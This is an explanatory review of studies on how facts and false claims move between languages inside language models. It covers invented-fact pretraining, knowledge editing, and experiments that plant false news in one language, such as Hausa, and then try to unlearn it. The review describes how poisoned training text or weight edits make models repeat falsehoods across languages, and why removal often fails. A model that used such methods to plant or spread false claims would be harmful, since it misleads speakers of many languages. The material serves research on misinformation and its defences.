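They found three stages in LLaMA2, which has 32 layers. The early layers identify what kind of fact the question is about, such as a capital city. From about layer 12 to layer 28, the model finds the answer in a form that depends little on the language of the question. Its internal states for the same question in English and another language become very similar in these layers, even when the other language is as different as Arabic. The last few layers turn the answer into a word in the right language.

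When Wang and colleagues converted LLaMA2's middle layers into words, most of the words were English, whatever the language of the question. LLaMA2's training text was 89.7% English. BLOOM's was 31.3% English, and its middle layers gave a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other European languages. The shared space seems to lean towards the languages that dominate training, which for most models means English.

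Recall often fails in a model's last layers. When LLaMA2 was asked in Chinese to name the capital of Canada, its middle layers pointed to Ottawa, but its final answer was Toronto. This was common among the wrong answers, with the correct answer ranking high in the middle layers before a wrong one overtook it near the end. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in OLMo-2, a newer model, which reached "London" but failed to turn it into the Spanish "Londres".

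To test this account, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a linear formula fitted to correct answers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Most of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so either the formula is crude or many failures happen before the last layers. The results on names suggest that some failures do happen earlier. A model can fail to connect a name in the question with what it has learned, or it may never have learned the fact.

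This makes disagreement as hard to interpret as agreement. If a chatbot repeats the malaria story in Hausa but gives a different answer in English, the story may not have reached the shared space, or it may have reached it but not come through in the English answer. The chatbot might repeat the story in English if asked differently.

These studies followed true facts, but Qi and colleagues also ran a small test with false ones. They edited the weights of BLOOM-3b so that its English output would name Microsoft, instead of Apple, as the company Steve Jobs worked for. They then compared the model's probabilities for the two answers in four other languages.

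| Language | RankC with English | Probability share of "Microsoft" before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 5% | 81% |
| Spanish | 52% | 7% | 88% |
| Vietnamese | 49% | 1% | 76% |
| Hungarian | 26% | 5% | 19% |
| Greek | 24% | 1% | 9% |

After each of the six edits, the model switched to the false answer in Spanish and Vietnamese and kept preferring the true one in Hungarian and Greek, although twice by only 55% to 45%. A false statement can thus spread from one language to another inside a model, and consistency scores give some idea of which languages it will reach.

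The comparison is flawed, however, because BLOOM's training languages included Spanish and Vietnamese but not Hungarian or Greek. The model's weakness in Hungarian and Greek may explain why the false claim didn't spread to them, regardless of their consistency with English. Editing a model directly is also very different from publishing web pages, so the pretraining experiments with invented facts are more relevant to the malaria story.

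### Training models to agree

If models often fail to express facts they have already learned, extra training might fix this without teaching them new facts. Von Rad and colleagues tested this with PolyFact, a set of 58,807 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, including Bengali and Swahili. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, the mostly English OLMo-2 and the more multilingual Qwen 2.5. Before the extra training, OLMo-2 answered only 1.7% of the test questions correctly in all 12 languages, and Qwen 2.5 answered 5.3%.

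They compared four methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers in each language separately. DCO, which comes from *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), aligns the probabilities of the answer options across languages. CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as the guide for every other language. The fourth method is their own version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question in all 12 languages and receives a reward for every correct answer, plus a bonus if all 12 are correct.

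The first row of the table below gives the starting scores in per cent, and the other rows show changes in percentage points. Accuracy is for PolyFact questions in the nine high-resource languages, and consistency is RankC on PolyFact. Free recall comes from a separate test in which the model wrote the answer without seeing any options.

| Method | OLMo-2: accuracy | OLMo-2: consistency | OLMo-2: free recall | Qwen 2.5: accuracy | Qwen 2.5: consistency | Qwen 2.5: free recall |
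|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.7 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 54.2 | 62.4 | 47.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy most and DCO raised consistency most, but neither did as much for free recall, which is closest to what a chatbot user experiences. CM-Align worked best for free recall in the mostly English model, and GRPO worked best in the multilingual one. GRPO also improved free recall in ten languages that were not part of the training, by 5.9 points in OLMo-2 and 8.2 in Qwen.

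Von Rad and colleagues continued pretraining both models on 235.5 million tokens of parallel text, mostly TED talks translated into several languages. Free recall fell by 7.5 points in OLMo-2 and 8.8 in Qwen. Ai and colleagues found that two other kinds of training made models clearly more consistent across languages, one that mixes languages within a sentence and one that explicitly matches words between languages. Ordinary instruction training had little effect.

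Von Rad and colleagues warn that better recall across languages could also make false associations more consistent, and their results show a hint of this. After DCO, the share of questions that OLMo-2 answered correctly in all 12 languages rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, but the share it got consistently wrong in all 12 also rose, from 1.5% to 4.1%.

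## Pretraining experiments with invented facts

Outsiders can't count how often a given fact appears in each language in a chatbot's training data. ECLeKTic, which relies on facts from a single Wikipedia edition, only partly solves this problem. Two experiments from September 2026 avoid it by controlling the training text. One added invented facts and the other deleted real ones. In both, small models transferred little of what they learned in one language to another.

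### Counting exposures to 2,048 invented facts

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text that was half English and half Arabic, or half English and half Russian. They mixed in 2,048 invented facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". For each fact, a commercial language model wrote 200 to 300 short documents per language in the style of adverts, news items and forum replies. The names appear in each language's own script, so the English and Arabic forms of "Arqous" share no tokens.

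The facts were in 16 groups of 128, and each group had a different pair of exposure counts, one for each language. An exposure is one appearance of a document about the fact, and each count was 0, 20, 100 or 1,000. For example, the facts in one group had about 1,000 exposures in Arabic and none in English. After training, the model answered five multiple-choice questions about every fact in each language. In a check with English-only models, accuracy rose from 34% with no exposures to about 96% with many, so small models can learn these facts.

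Gaber and colleagues then fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

accuracy in A = α + *β*_A × *N*_A + *β*_B × *N*_B

*N*_A and *N*_B are the numbers of exposures to a fact in languages A and B, and α is the accuracy with no exposures. *β*_A is the gain in language A from each exposure in A, and *β*_B is the gain in A from each exposure in B. The cross-lingual equivalence score from B to A is the ratio of the two gains:

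score = 100 × *β*_B / *β*_A

A score of 100% means that an Arabic exposure improves English answers as much as an English exposure does, and 0% means that it does not improve them at all. Because the score is a ratio, a model does not score higher just because it learns everything better.

In one small English–Arabic model, α for English answers was 0.489, *β*_A was 0.00049 and *β*_B was 0.0000031. By the formula, 1,000 English exposures raise accuracy in English by 49 percentage points, while 1,000 Arabic exposures raise it by 0.3 points. The Arabic-to-English score is therefore about 0.6%. The average of this score and the English-to-Arabic score is 0.9%.

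Dividing 100 by the score gives the number of exposures in the other language that are worth one native exposure.

| Languages | Model size (parameters) | Score | Foreign exposures worth one native exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% | 111 |
| English–Russian | 360 million | 1.9% | 53 |
| English–Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% | 17 |

If Hausa behaved like Arabic, forty Hausa pages with the malaria story would have less effect on the small model than half an English page, and about the same effect on the larger model as two English pages.

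These figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so the true value could be zero or high enough for 14 Arabic exposures to match one English exposure. Each score also comes from a single training run. Gaber and colleagues warn against interpreting differences of a few points, but they conclude from a five-point difference that the problem is milder in larger models.

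Their second formula gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. The straight line counts every exposure equally, but a model learns far more from the first few exposures than from later ones. A curved formula that allows for this fits the data better, and gives scores of 0.15% for the small English–Arabic model and 0.09% for the large one. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the parts of the curved formula can compensate for one another, which makes its score hard to interpret. Both formulas show very little spread, but they lead to different conclusions about whether size helps.

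Models trained on both halves of the text still predicted English slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone. A model can evidently gain some general skill from a second language without gaining access to the facts stated in that language.

### Remedies that did not work

Gaber and colleagues used the small English–Arabic model to test two of several proposed methods for bringing languages closer together during pretraining. The first replaces random words with their translations, so that English and Arabic appear in the same sentence. Its best score across nine settings was 2.2%. The second adds a training goal that rewards similar internal states when the model processes matching English and Arabic passages. Its best score was 2.5%. Neither result is distinguishable from the 0.9% baseline.

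A study from Apple, *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (Sedova, Schluter and colleagues, 2026), reports more success with swapped words. The researchers replaced up to 70% of the words in 90% of their English text with dictionary translations. They tested models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on translated school science and common-sense questions. At 1.3 billion parameters, average scores in German, French, Chinese and Hindi rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points, while English scores fell by 1.3 to 3.5 points.

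Results were mixed in four languages that actually have little text. In models of the same size, swapping words throughout the English text raised the score by 0.7 points in Yoruba, left it unchanged in Swahili and lowered it in Igbo and Amharic. The dictionaries for these languages were small, with about 4,200 entries for Swahili compared with 48,000 for German.

The results of both studies can be correct. Sedova and colleagues swapped more words than Gaber and colleagues did, and they measured task performance rather than whether particular facts carried over from one language to another. A model may get better at interpreting German questions without recalling more of what it learned in English.

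### Two copies of English

Arabic differs from English in script, grammar and subject matter, so a low score between them doesn't show which difference caused it. Gaber and colleagues removed all of these differences by training a model on two copies of English. Their models have a vocabulary of 65,536 numbered tokens. In the second copy, they added 65,536 to every number, so token 500 became token 66,036. The words, the grammar and the way the text splits into tokens stayed the same, but they gave the model no indication that tokens 500 and 66,036 meant the same thing.

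The score was −2.6%, effectively zero given the noise. It was −1.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and −0.1% when both copies contained the same documents apart from the invented facts. Separate tokens alone are therefore enough to stop facts from spreading.

To see why, Gaber and colleagues examined the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. The two copies had learned a similar arrangement of words, and a simple formula could turn much of one arrangement into the other. But the embeddings of matching tokens were hardly more similar than those of random pairs, as if one arrangement had been rotated relative to the other.

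They then forced each pair of matching tokens to share part of its embedding. The score was still only 8.6% with 20% of the embedding shared, but it jumped to 82.7% with 50% shared and reached 95.8% with 90%. When the two copies fully shared only the most frequent 2% of tokens, which make up about half of running text, the score was 59.9%.

The score was 78.6% when matching tokens started training with the same embedding and their embeddings could then change. Gaber and colleagues take the shortfall from 100% as evidence that pretraining pulls matching tokens apart.

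Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, also used renumbered tokens and found little sharing. They trained models of 1 million to about 1 billion parameters on up to eight copies of English, and measured how well the models predicted text rather than whether they recalled facts. Models trained on more copies learned more slowly. One small model trained on eight copies needed five times as many training steps to predict text as well as a model trained on a single copy.

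Howe and Wingate also gave models pairs of identical passages, one in each copy, as translation exercises. The models learned to translate almost perfectly. With two copies, however, the exercises did not help the models share what they had learned between copies, and with eight copies they helped only when translation pairs made up a large part of the training text. A model's ability to translate between Hausa and English may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that a claim can spread between them.

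### When a few shared words are enough

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) got language models to transfer facts between languages with almost no words in common. They trained tiny models (about 2 million parameters) on sentences about where and when invented people were born and died, written in two artificial languages that shared only names, cities and years. Every model recalled nearly all the facts in the language it had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

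Transfer of facts between the two languages depended on whether a model came to represent the same fact similarly in both early in training. When 30% of the facts appeared in both languages, one model developed these shared representations and later answered perfectly in either language. When only 8% appeared in both, a similar model grouped sentences by language instead of by meaning, and many facts did not transfer.

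Blum and colleagues argue that a model keeps languages separate when they are easy to tell apart and the language of a text helps predict its content. For example, Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so a model benefits early on from keeping track of the language. They tested this by adding new facts until every city and year was equally common in both languages. The model then transferred more facts between the languages, even though no more facts appeared in both than before.

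This does not fully explain the result with two copies of English. When those copies had the same documents, ordinary subject matter did not indicate which copy the model was processing, and facts still did not spread. The most likely reason for the difference is that shared names and cities linked the artificial languages, while the two copies of English had no such link.

The shared spelling of Kano should help the malaria story spread between Hausa and English. But a Hausa page is far more likely than an English one to mention Kano, and by Blum and colleagues' reasoning, that makes the model more likely to keep Hausa separate from English. Local news would then be among the hardest material to transfer between languages. This extrapolates from models thousands of times smaller than a chatbot.

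### Writing Arabic in English tokens

If separate tokens are the barrier, one solution is to remove them, as Gaber and colleagues did with word-wise translation. This method replaces each Arabic word with an English one but keeps the Arabic word order and grammar. An Arabic sentence about languages that fail to share knowledge becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The model works entirely in English tokens, and software turns the text back into Arabic, so the user sees only Arabic. Where two Arabic words have the same English translation, such as "dog", one of them becomes "dog1" so that the software can tell them apart.

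| Languages | Model size (parameters) | Ordinary tokens | Word-wise translation | Foreign exposures worth one native exposure after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% | 8 |
| English–Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% | 8 |
| English–Russian | 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% | 4 |

For the first result, the more reliable figure is the difference of 11.7 points, with a confidence interval of 7.5 to 16.1 points. Gaber and colleagues describe the result as a 14-fold improvement, but that ratio means little because its denominator could be zero.

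The size of the gain also depends on the formula. With the curved formula, word-wise translation raises the small English–Arabic model's score only from 0.15% to 0.49%. A thousand exposures in the other language then have about the same effect as five native ones, up from one or two. Word-wise translation clearly helps, but perhaps much less than the headline figure suggests.

The translations have to be correct. When Gaber and colleagues shuffled the dictionary so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English one, the score fell to 3.0%. When they spelled the Arabic words in Latin letters without translating them, the score was −0.3%. A shared alphabet therefore helps only where the same string of letters means the same thing in both languages, as with names and borrowed words. Hausa and English share some such words, but Gaber and colleagues did not pair English with another real language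 written in the Latin alphabet.

Separate tokens can't fully explain the loss either. Even with English tokens throughout, an exposure in one language was only about an eighth as effective in the other. Sharing half of each embedding, which was nearly enough for the two copies of English, raised the score for Arabic to only 1.7%. The remaining loss presumably comes from differences in grammar and from words whose meanings only partly match.

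The method also makes a chatbot slower and more expensive to run, because translated Arabic uses about 30% more tokens than ordinary Arabic.

### Deleting facts from Persian text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested whether a model could transfer real facts from English to Persian. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained only on English and code, then continued pretraining it on up to 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to stop it from forgetting. Beforehand, they deleted 500 chosen facts from the Persian text, such as the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. If the model could still state a deleted fact in Persian, it had either transferred it from English or guessed.

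Deleting a fact was difficult. Oji and colleagues first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Einstein and Princeton. Accuracy in Persian fell only from 46.6% to 40.0%. Of the facts the model got wrong in English, it still got 30.1% right in Persian, so it was probably learning them from neighbouring sentences. Next, they removed every sentence that named the subject, which made up 8.5% of the text, and accuracy fell to 32.4%. Removing a similar amount of text at random, while keeping the facts, had no effect.

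If developers try to remove a false claim from their training text by deleting only the sentences that state it, the model may still learn the claim from the rest of the page.

With every mention of the subjects removed, the model answered 258 of 500 questions (51.6%) correctly in English. It answered 103 of those 258 correctly in Persian too, a transfer score of 39.9%. Each question had five possible answers, so some correct answers would come from luck alone. The original English model, which had no training in Persian, answered 26.0% of all the Persian questions correctly, and Oji and colleagues treat this as the floor. Its transfer score was 27.5%.

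As a rough correction for guessing, suppose the model guesses correctly 27.5% of the time when a fact has not carried over. A transfer score of 39.9% then means that about 17% of the facts it got right in English had carried over. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since some of the English answers were also lucky guesses.

The transfer score also depends on the choice of wrong answers. In the main test, the wrong answers were similar to the right one, so a question about an Iranian scholar's birthplace offered several Iranian cities. When Oji and colleagues drew the wrong answers at random from other questions of the same type, the score rose from 39.9% to 49.9%. A model can guess the birthplace from a Persian name if only one of the five cities is in Iran. Easy wrong answers can therefore make a model seem to have transferred facts that it never knew.

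### How often the subject appears in English

Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English training text scored barely above the floor. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, the transfer score was 46% to 51%. Even on the most famous of these subjects, the model scored well below the 82% achieved by a model trained on the complete Persian text.

The equivalence score from the English–Arabic experiment fits this pattern well. At 0.9%, 1,000 English mentions would have the effect of 9 in the other language, and 100,000 would have the effect of 900, which is more than enough to learn a fact. This is only a plausibility check, because many mentions of Einstein don't refer to Princeton, and the invented facts never appeared more than about 1,000 times in either language.

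Oji and colleagues also compared 386 facts about globally known subjects with 114 about subjects from the Persian-speaking world, such as historical figures. The transfer score was 41.5% for the first group and 25.0% for the second. They attribute the gap to how rarely English text mentions the Persian subjects, which had a median of 284 mentions, versus 196,000 for the global ones.

The second score, however, is weak evidence about transfer. The model got only 21.1% of the Persian-related facts right in English, about what guessing would give. By these percentages, the 25.0% score comes from 6 correct answers out of 24. The model had mostly never learned these facts in English, so it had almost nothing to carry over. A false story on a handful of websites would face the same obstacle, because a model would have to learn it in one language before it could spread to others.

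### From small models to chatbots

The largest model in these experiments has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 140 billion tokens. Current chatbots use much larger models trained on far more text. In the original ECLeKTic test, Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over about 65% of the facts it knew, which is hard to reconcile with the scores near zero here. The two measures differ, because the equivalence score measures the value of a single exposure, while ECLeKTic covers only facts that a model has already learned well. Even so, a commercial model probably shares more between languages than these small ones do.

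Part of the reason may be that Gaber and colleagues made sure no document in the training text appeared in both English and Arabic, whereas a real web crawl contains many translated pages. Some of these pages repeat the fact in another language, and others may help the model match words between languages. Howe and Wingate's results suggest that translations don't reliably make a model transfer what it learns between languages, but their models were also small.

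The choice of languages could bias the results in either direction. Arabic, Russian and Persian use a different script from English, which makes spread harder. But the researchers also made each language at least half of the text the model processed at that stage. Hausa would be a tiny fraction of a normal training mixture, and neither team tested a low-resource language in its usual proportion.

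None of the models in the two main experiments were post-trained either. Von Rad and colleagues showed that post-training can help a model express facts it already holds in other languages, and experiments that fine-tune existing models on false news have found much more spread across languages. The low scores therefore measure the effect of pretraining in small models, not what a chatbot user will see.

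In one respect, invented facts are a better stand-in for false news than true facts are. No other text mentions Arqous, so nothing in the training data contradicts the claim about celery. Similarly, nothing would contradict the malaria story if no other outlet had covered it.

### Better transfer also carries falsehoods

Developers want facts to cross languages so that a Hausa speaker, for example, can get an answer that exists only in English text. But none of these methods checks whether a statement is true, so they probably help false claims spread too. The experiment with word-wise translation already shows this for one kind of falsehood, because Arqous does not exist and every increase in the score meant that an untrue statement had spread further. It did not test claims that contradict something the model has already learned.

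In the closest test of such claims, *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) changed the internal numbers of Llama-3.1-8B to replace true facts with false ones in English. With the most effective editing method, the model then favored the false answer in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but in only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Chance alone would give about 50%, so those last figures may reflect very little spread.

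Verma and colleagues also trained the model to represent the same fact more similarly across languages. Afterwards, the edits carried over better in some cases, but the model did worse on other tasks. This supports the inference only weakly, and editing a model is very different from publishing false news for a crawler to find.

Training a model to answer consistently across languages carries a similar risk. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, tested a method that, like CM-Align, uses the model's English answers as the guide for other languages. A method that always does this will also copy mistakes in the English answers. On a broad test of knowledge, the method raised the consistency of Google's Gemma 3 by 5.3 points but lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. DCO, which von Rad and colleagues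 also tested, usually improved both.

Most concern about low-resource languages is about claims that spread from them into English. Word-wise translation helped more in that direction, with a score of 17.9% from Arabic to English and 7.3% from English to Arabic. Gaber and colleagues think this is because the translated Arabic uses only part of the English vocabulary. If the same held in a commercial model, a developer who adopted the method to serve Arabic speakers would also make the model's English answers more dependent on what Arabic websites publish.

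Better transfer between languages would also spread corrections. Where reporters have covered a subject well in English, Arabic speakers would benefit more from that work, and it would do more to counter false Arabic pages. It would not counter the malaria story, because nobody has written a correction.

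## Planting false news in one language and trying to remove it

*Every Language Counts* (Lu and Koehn, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the malaria story. The researchers trained models on false news in one language at a time, including Hausa, and then questioned each model in nine languages. The claims spread much further than the invented facts in the pretraining experiments. Most attempts to remove the false claims worked in some languages but had no effect or backfired in others. A version with the same main conclusions appeared at a conference in November 2025 as *Learn and Unlearn*.

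### How the false news was planted

Lu and Koehn started with 100 news articles and added a false detail to a copy of each. One article is about an exhibition of AI art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Its false version adds that, according to a leaked report, some works contain subliminal messages meant to influence visitors.

OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrote each real article in 100 ways and each false one in 20, which gave 10,000 real texts and 2,000 false ones. Translation software then translated the false texts into German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian. The real texts stayed in English because the experiment was meant to imitate a developer whose filters catch false news in English but miss it in other languages.

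Nine copies of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, were each trained on all the real texts in English and the false texts in one language, and then on 1,000 English questions and answers about the real articles. A tenth copy, the control, had the same training without any false news.

For the test, Lu and Koehn wrote 100 questions about the false details and translated them into every language. They used GPT-4 to check whether each answer contained the false detail. People who rechecked a sample without seeing GPT-4's results largely agreed with them.

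| False news and question | Answers with the false detail, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both in the same language | at least 60 |
| Both in Hausa | 82 |
| In two different high-resource languages | often over 40 |
| At least one in a low-resource language | typically over 20 |
| No false news (control) | almost none |

False news in English spread the most. The less another language resembled English, the less often false news in that language reached English.

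The paper contradicts itself on how often the Hausa model gave false answers in English, the case that matters most for the malaria story. It states that this model gave at most 11 false answers in any language other than Hausa, but also that every model gave at least 20 when asked in English. Even the lower figure would be well above the control, but it would mean that little of what the model had learned in Hausa transferred to English.

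Small differences between languages could easily be due to chance. Each result comes from a single training run and 100 questions, and a count of 20 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%.

### Conditions that helped the claims spread

A question such as "What controversial discovery was made about some of the artworks" presupposes a controversy, so a model might invent one. But the control model almost never produced the planted details when given the same questions. Invention therefore can't be the main explanation, and the other models must have learned the details from the false articles.

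The leading questions still make the claims easier to recall. Someone who asked only what was on at the museum might never hear about subliminal messages. But leading questions are realistic for people who have already heard a rumour, like the user who asks about the malaria drug.

The real English articles probably helped too. Each false article in Hausa was a translation of a real English story with a false detail added, and the model also trained on 100 English versions of the real story. It could learn from these which Hausa names and events matched the English ones. The English practice questions then trained it to recall details of the same events. The malaria story would get no such help, because nobody has written about the event in English.

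The real articles didn't contradict the false ones either, because they described the exhibition without mentioning subliminal messages. The false texts also made up a sixth of everything the models processed in this round of training, a far larger share than a few Hausa web pages would have in a normal training mixture.

The count also includes answers that many users couldn't read. When models repeated a false detail in reply to a question in a high-resource language, 30% of the answers were at least partly in the language of the false news, compared with 3% for questions about the real articles. A French speaker might get the false claim in Russian, which counts as spread but would mislead few people who asked in French. The difference suggests that the models had partly associated the claims with the language they learned them in.

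### How the removal works

Machine unlearning is further training that tries to make a model lose something it has learned, without training it again from the beginning. Lu and Koehn used this formula:

minimise over θ: (average of ℓ(*x* | θ) for *x* in *R*) − (average of ℓ(*x* | θ) for *x* in *F*)

θ stands for the model's internal numbers, *R* for the real articles and *F* for the false ones. The loss, ℓ(*x* | θ), measures how badly the model predicts a text *x*. Training lowers the loss on the real articles and raises it on the false ones.

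Suppose the loss starts at 2.0 on the real articles and 1.5 on the false ones, so the formula gives 0.5. If training changes these to 2.2 and 6.0, the formula gives −3.8, which counts as a large improvement. The formula doesn't limit how high the loss on the false articles can go, and a model can raise it by getting worse at the language of those articles. Lu and Koehn therefore stopped the training once the model's answers about the real articles were more than 20% worse.

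They kept the real articles in English and changed only the language of the false ones. The table shows how the number of false answers changed for models whose false news was not in English.

| Language of the false articles used for removal | Asked in English | Asked in the language of the false news | Asked in other high-resource languages | Asked in other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
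| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | smaller drop, sometimes a rise |
| The language of the false news | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | – | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half the language of the false news | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed |

### Removal in one language

A developer who tested only in English would think that removal in English had worked. But in the language of the false news, the number of false answers fell by about half and then stopped falling. If Hausa followed the average, its 82 false answers would drop only to about 37. When the false news was in English, removal in English got rid of 94% of the false answers across all languages.

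Removing the false news in the language it was planted in had nearly the opposite effect. False answers fell in that language and in low-resource languages, but rose by 11% in English. That rise is small, since a model that started with 30 false answers in English would give about three more.

This method also damaged the models. Lu and Koehn repeated the experiment on a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions, and tested it on translated school maths and science questions. After they tried to remove the false news in the language it was planted in, accuracy fell from 92% to 67% in English, from 77% to 30% in Chinese and from 30% to 7% in Hausa. A model this badly damaged may give fewer false answers in low-resource languages because it gives fewer coherent answers of any kind.

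A likely reason is that, if the real articles are in English and the false ones are in Hausa, the model can satisfy the formula by getting worse at Hausa instead of dropping the false claims. That doesn't explain why the model's English got worse too.

Lu and Koehn also tried to remove false news using articles in a related language. Dutch articles reduced the number of false answers by 27 when the false news was in German, but Hindi articles reduced it by only 3 when it was in Urdu. Hindi and Urdu are very similar when spoken but use different scripts, while Dutch and German share one. Two language pairs are too few to establish that script caused the difference, but the result fits other evidence that script affects how well facts transfer between languages.

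### Removal in several languages

Using twenty other languages, from Spanish to Kamba and Aymara, reduced false answers in the three of those languages that Lu and Koehn checked, but increased them in the languages outside the set. A 117% increase would take a model from 20 false answers to about 43.

Lu and Koehn conclude that unlearning pushed the false information out of some languages and into others. Their counts show that false answers became more common, but they don't show that the information moved inside the model. The method was also weak in each language, because even after they doubled the number of false articles, each language had only one or two versions of each story, and machine translation into some of these languages is poor.

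The mixture of English and the original language worked with almost no loss of accuracy, which stayed at 92% in English and 30% in Hausa and fell by two points in Chinese. Lu and Koehn argue that the mixture makes the model forget the claims themselves instead of general features of a language. The training may also do less harm to each language because it uses only half as many false articles in each.

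To use this method, a developer has to know which language a claim came from. Lu and Koehn show that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, can reveal this. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means the model predicts every token with certainty. The false articles in Armenian had a perplexity of 1.09 in the model trained on them, compared with 3.43 in ordinary Llama 3. For translations of the same articles into other languages, perplexity fell much less or not at all.

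This test only helps once someone suspects a particular claim. A developer who suspected the malaria story could translate it into fifty languages and find that Hausa stood out. The result may also be much less clear for a claim that appeared a few times among trillions of training tokens than for one that appeared in 20 versions during a short round of training.

### Other studies of unlearning

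*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also notes that removing information in English usually has limited and inconsistent effects in other languages. It suggests that the effect depends on how much of the model the languages share. If they share only part of it, removal can succeed in one language and leave traces in another.

Researchers disagree about what causes these effects. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) criticises earlier work for explaining them mainly by how much text each language has, and also examines how similar the languages are. Lu and Koehn's choice of languages could help settle this, since two of their four high-resource languages and two of their four low-resource ones use the Latin alphabet. But their analysis of removal mostly compares the averages for high-resource and low-resource languages, which can't show an effect of script.

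A single average can hide a language in which removal failed, so researchers have also proposed better scores. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) proposes two, one for the overall quality of removal across languages and one for how consistently information disappears from pairs of languages. Removal in English alone would do badly in this experiment on a measure like the second, even though it cleared 90% of the false answers in English.

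### Changing a single fact directly

Knowledge editing directly replaces a fact in a model. *Editing Across Languages*, a survey by Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi (2025), reports that researchers have mostly studied it within a single language. Testing English edits in other languages shows how a changed fact spreads without new articles about it.

Verma and colleagues' edits to Llama-3.1-8B carried over to German much better than to Hindi, Urdu or Chinese, and they found a similar decline on a second set of facts. With the same editing method, the model favoured the new answer in 76% of cases in English, 59% in German and 37% in Hindi. Another method scored higher in German (83%) than in English (76%), so these scores are only a rough guide to how far an edit has spread.

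The editing methods treat part of a layer as a lookup table. The subject of a sentence produces a list of numbers called a key, and the layer returns another list, the value, which helps determine the answer. An English edit changes the value that the English key returns. For the edit to work in Hindi, the Hindi key must be similar enough to trigger the change, and that change must produce the new answer in Hindi.

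Verma and colleagues express the part of the edit that goes missing as

‖*g*‖² / ‖*r*₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖*r*⊥‖² / ‖*r*₁‖²

Here *r*₁ is the change the edit makes in English, and *g* is the gap between the change needed in Hindi and the change that occurs there. The Hindi key triggers a fraction α of the English change. γ measures how much of the change needed in Hindi lies in the same direction as *r*₁, and *r*⊥ is the part in other directions.

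Suppose Hindi needs a change the same size as the English one, but at a 60-degree angle to it. Then γ is 0.5 and the last term is 0.75. Without any edit, α is 0 and the total gap is 1. In the experiments, α stayed below 0.08 for Hindi in every layer, and at 0.08 the gap is still about 0.93. For German, α reached about 0.4, which would reduce the gap to 0.76 at the same angle. No value of α can bring the gap below 0.75, because an edit calculated only from English has no component in the other directions.

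The angle in this example is made up, but Verma and colleagues found that the last term was the main obstacle in their models. *CLM-Bench* (2026), a test of editing across languages, supports this. The changes needed for edits in different languages were nearly perpendicular, and an edit made in several languages together was almost exactly the sum of the separate edits.

That resembles the need to remove false news in both English and its original language. But in Lu and Koehn's experiments, removing it in those two languages also removed it from the other seven, which should not have happened if every language needed its own change. Training on many articles probably changes a model in ways that these edits don't.

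Researchers can also train a model in advance to apply an edit in other languages. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) did this with Llama 2 and improved average results for English edits by 6.76% over the best earlier method. The technique would spread corrections and false edits equally well.

### Why false news spread further than invented facts

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

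| | Gaber and colleagues | Oji and colleagues | Lu and Koehn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at the start | untrained | trained on English and code | Llama 3 8B, already multilingual |
| Order of learning | facts and both languages together | facts in English, then Persian | languages first, then false claims |
| Test | multiple choice | choice of five endings | free answers to leading questions |
| Result | one foreign exposure worth 0.9–5.9% of a native one | 39.9% of facts known in English also correct in Persian, with a floor of 27.5% | usually 20 or more false answers out of 100 across languages |

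Some of the gap comes from the different measures. The cross-lingual equivalence score measures the value of one exposure, while Lu and Koehn counted answers after 20 versions of each claim. At the highest score in the table, 20 foreign texts would be worth about 1.2 native ones. In an earlier experiment, another 8-billion-parameter model accepted 8% of false facts after a single document. A low equivalence score can therefore occur alongside a noticeable number of false answers, though probably not 40 out of 100.

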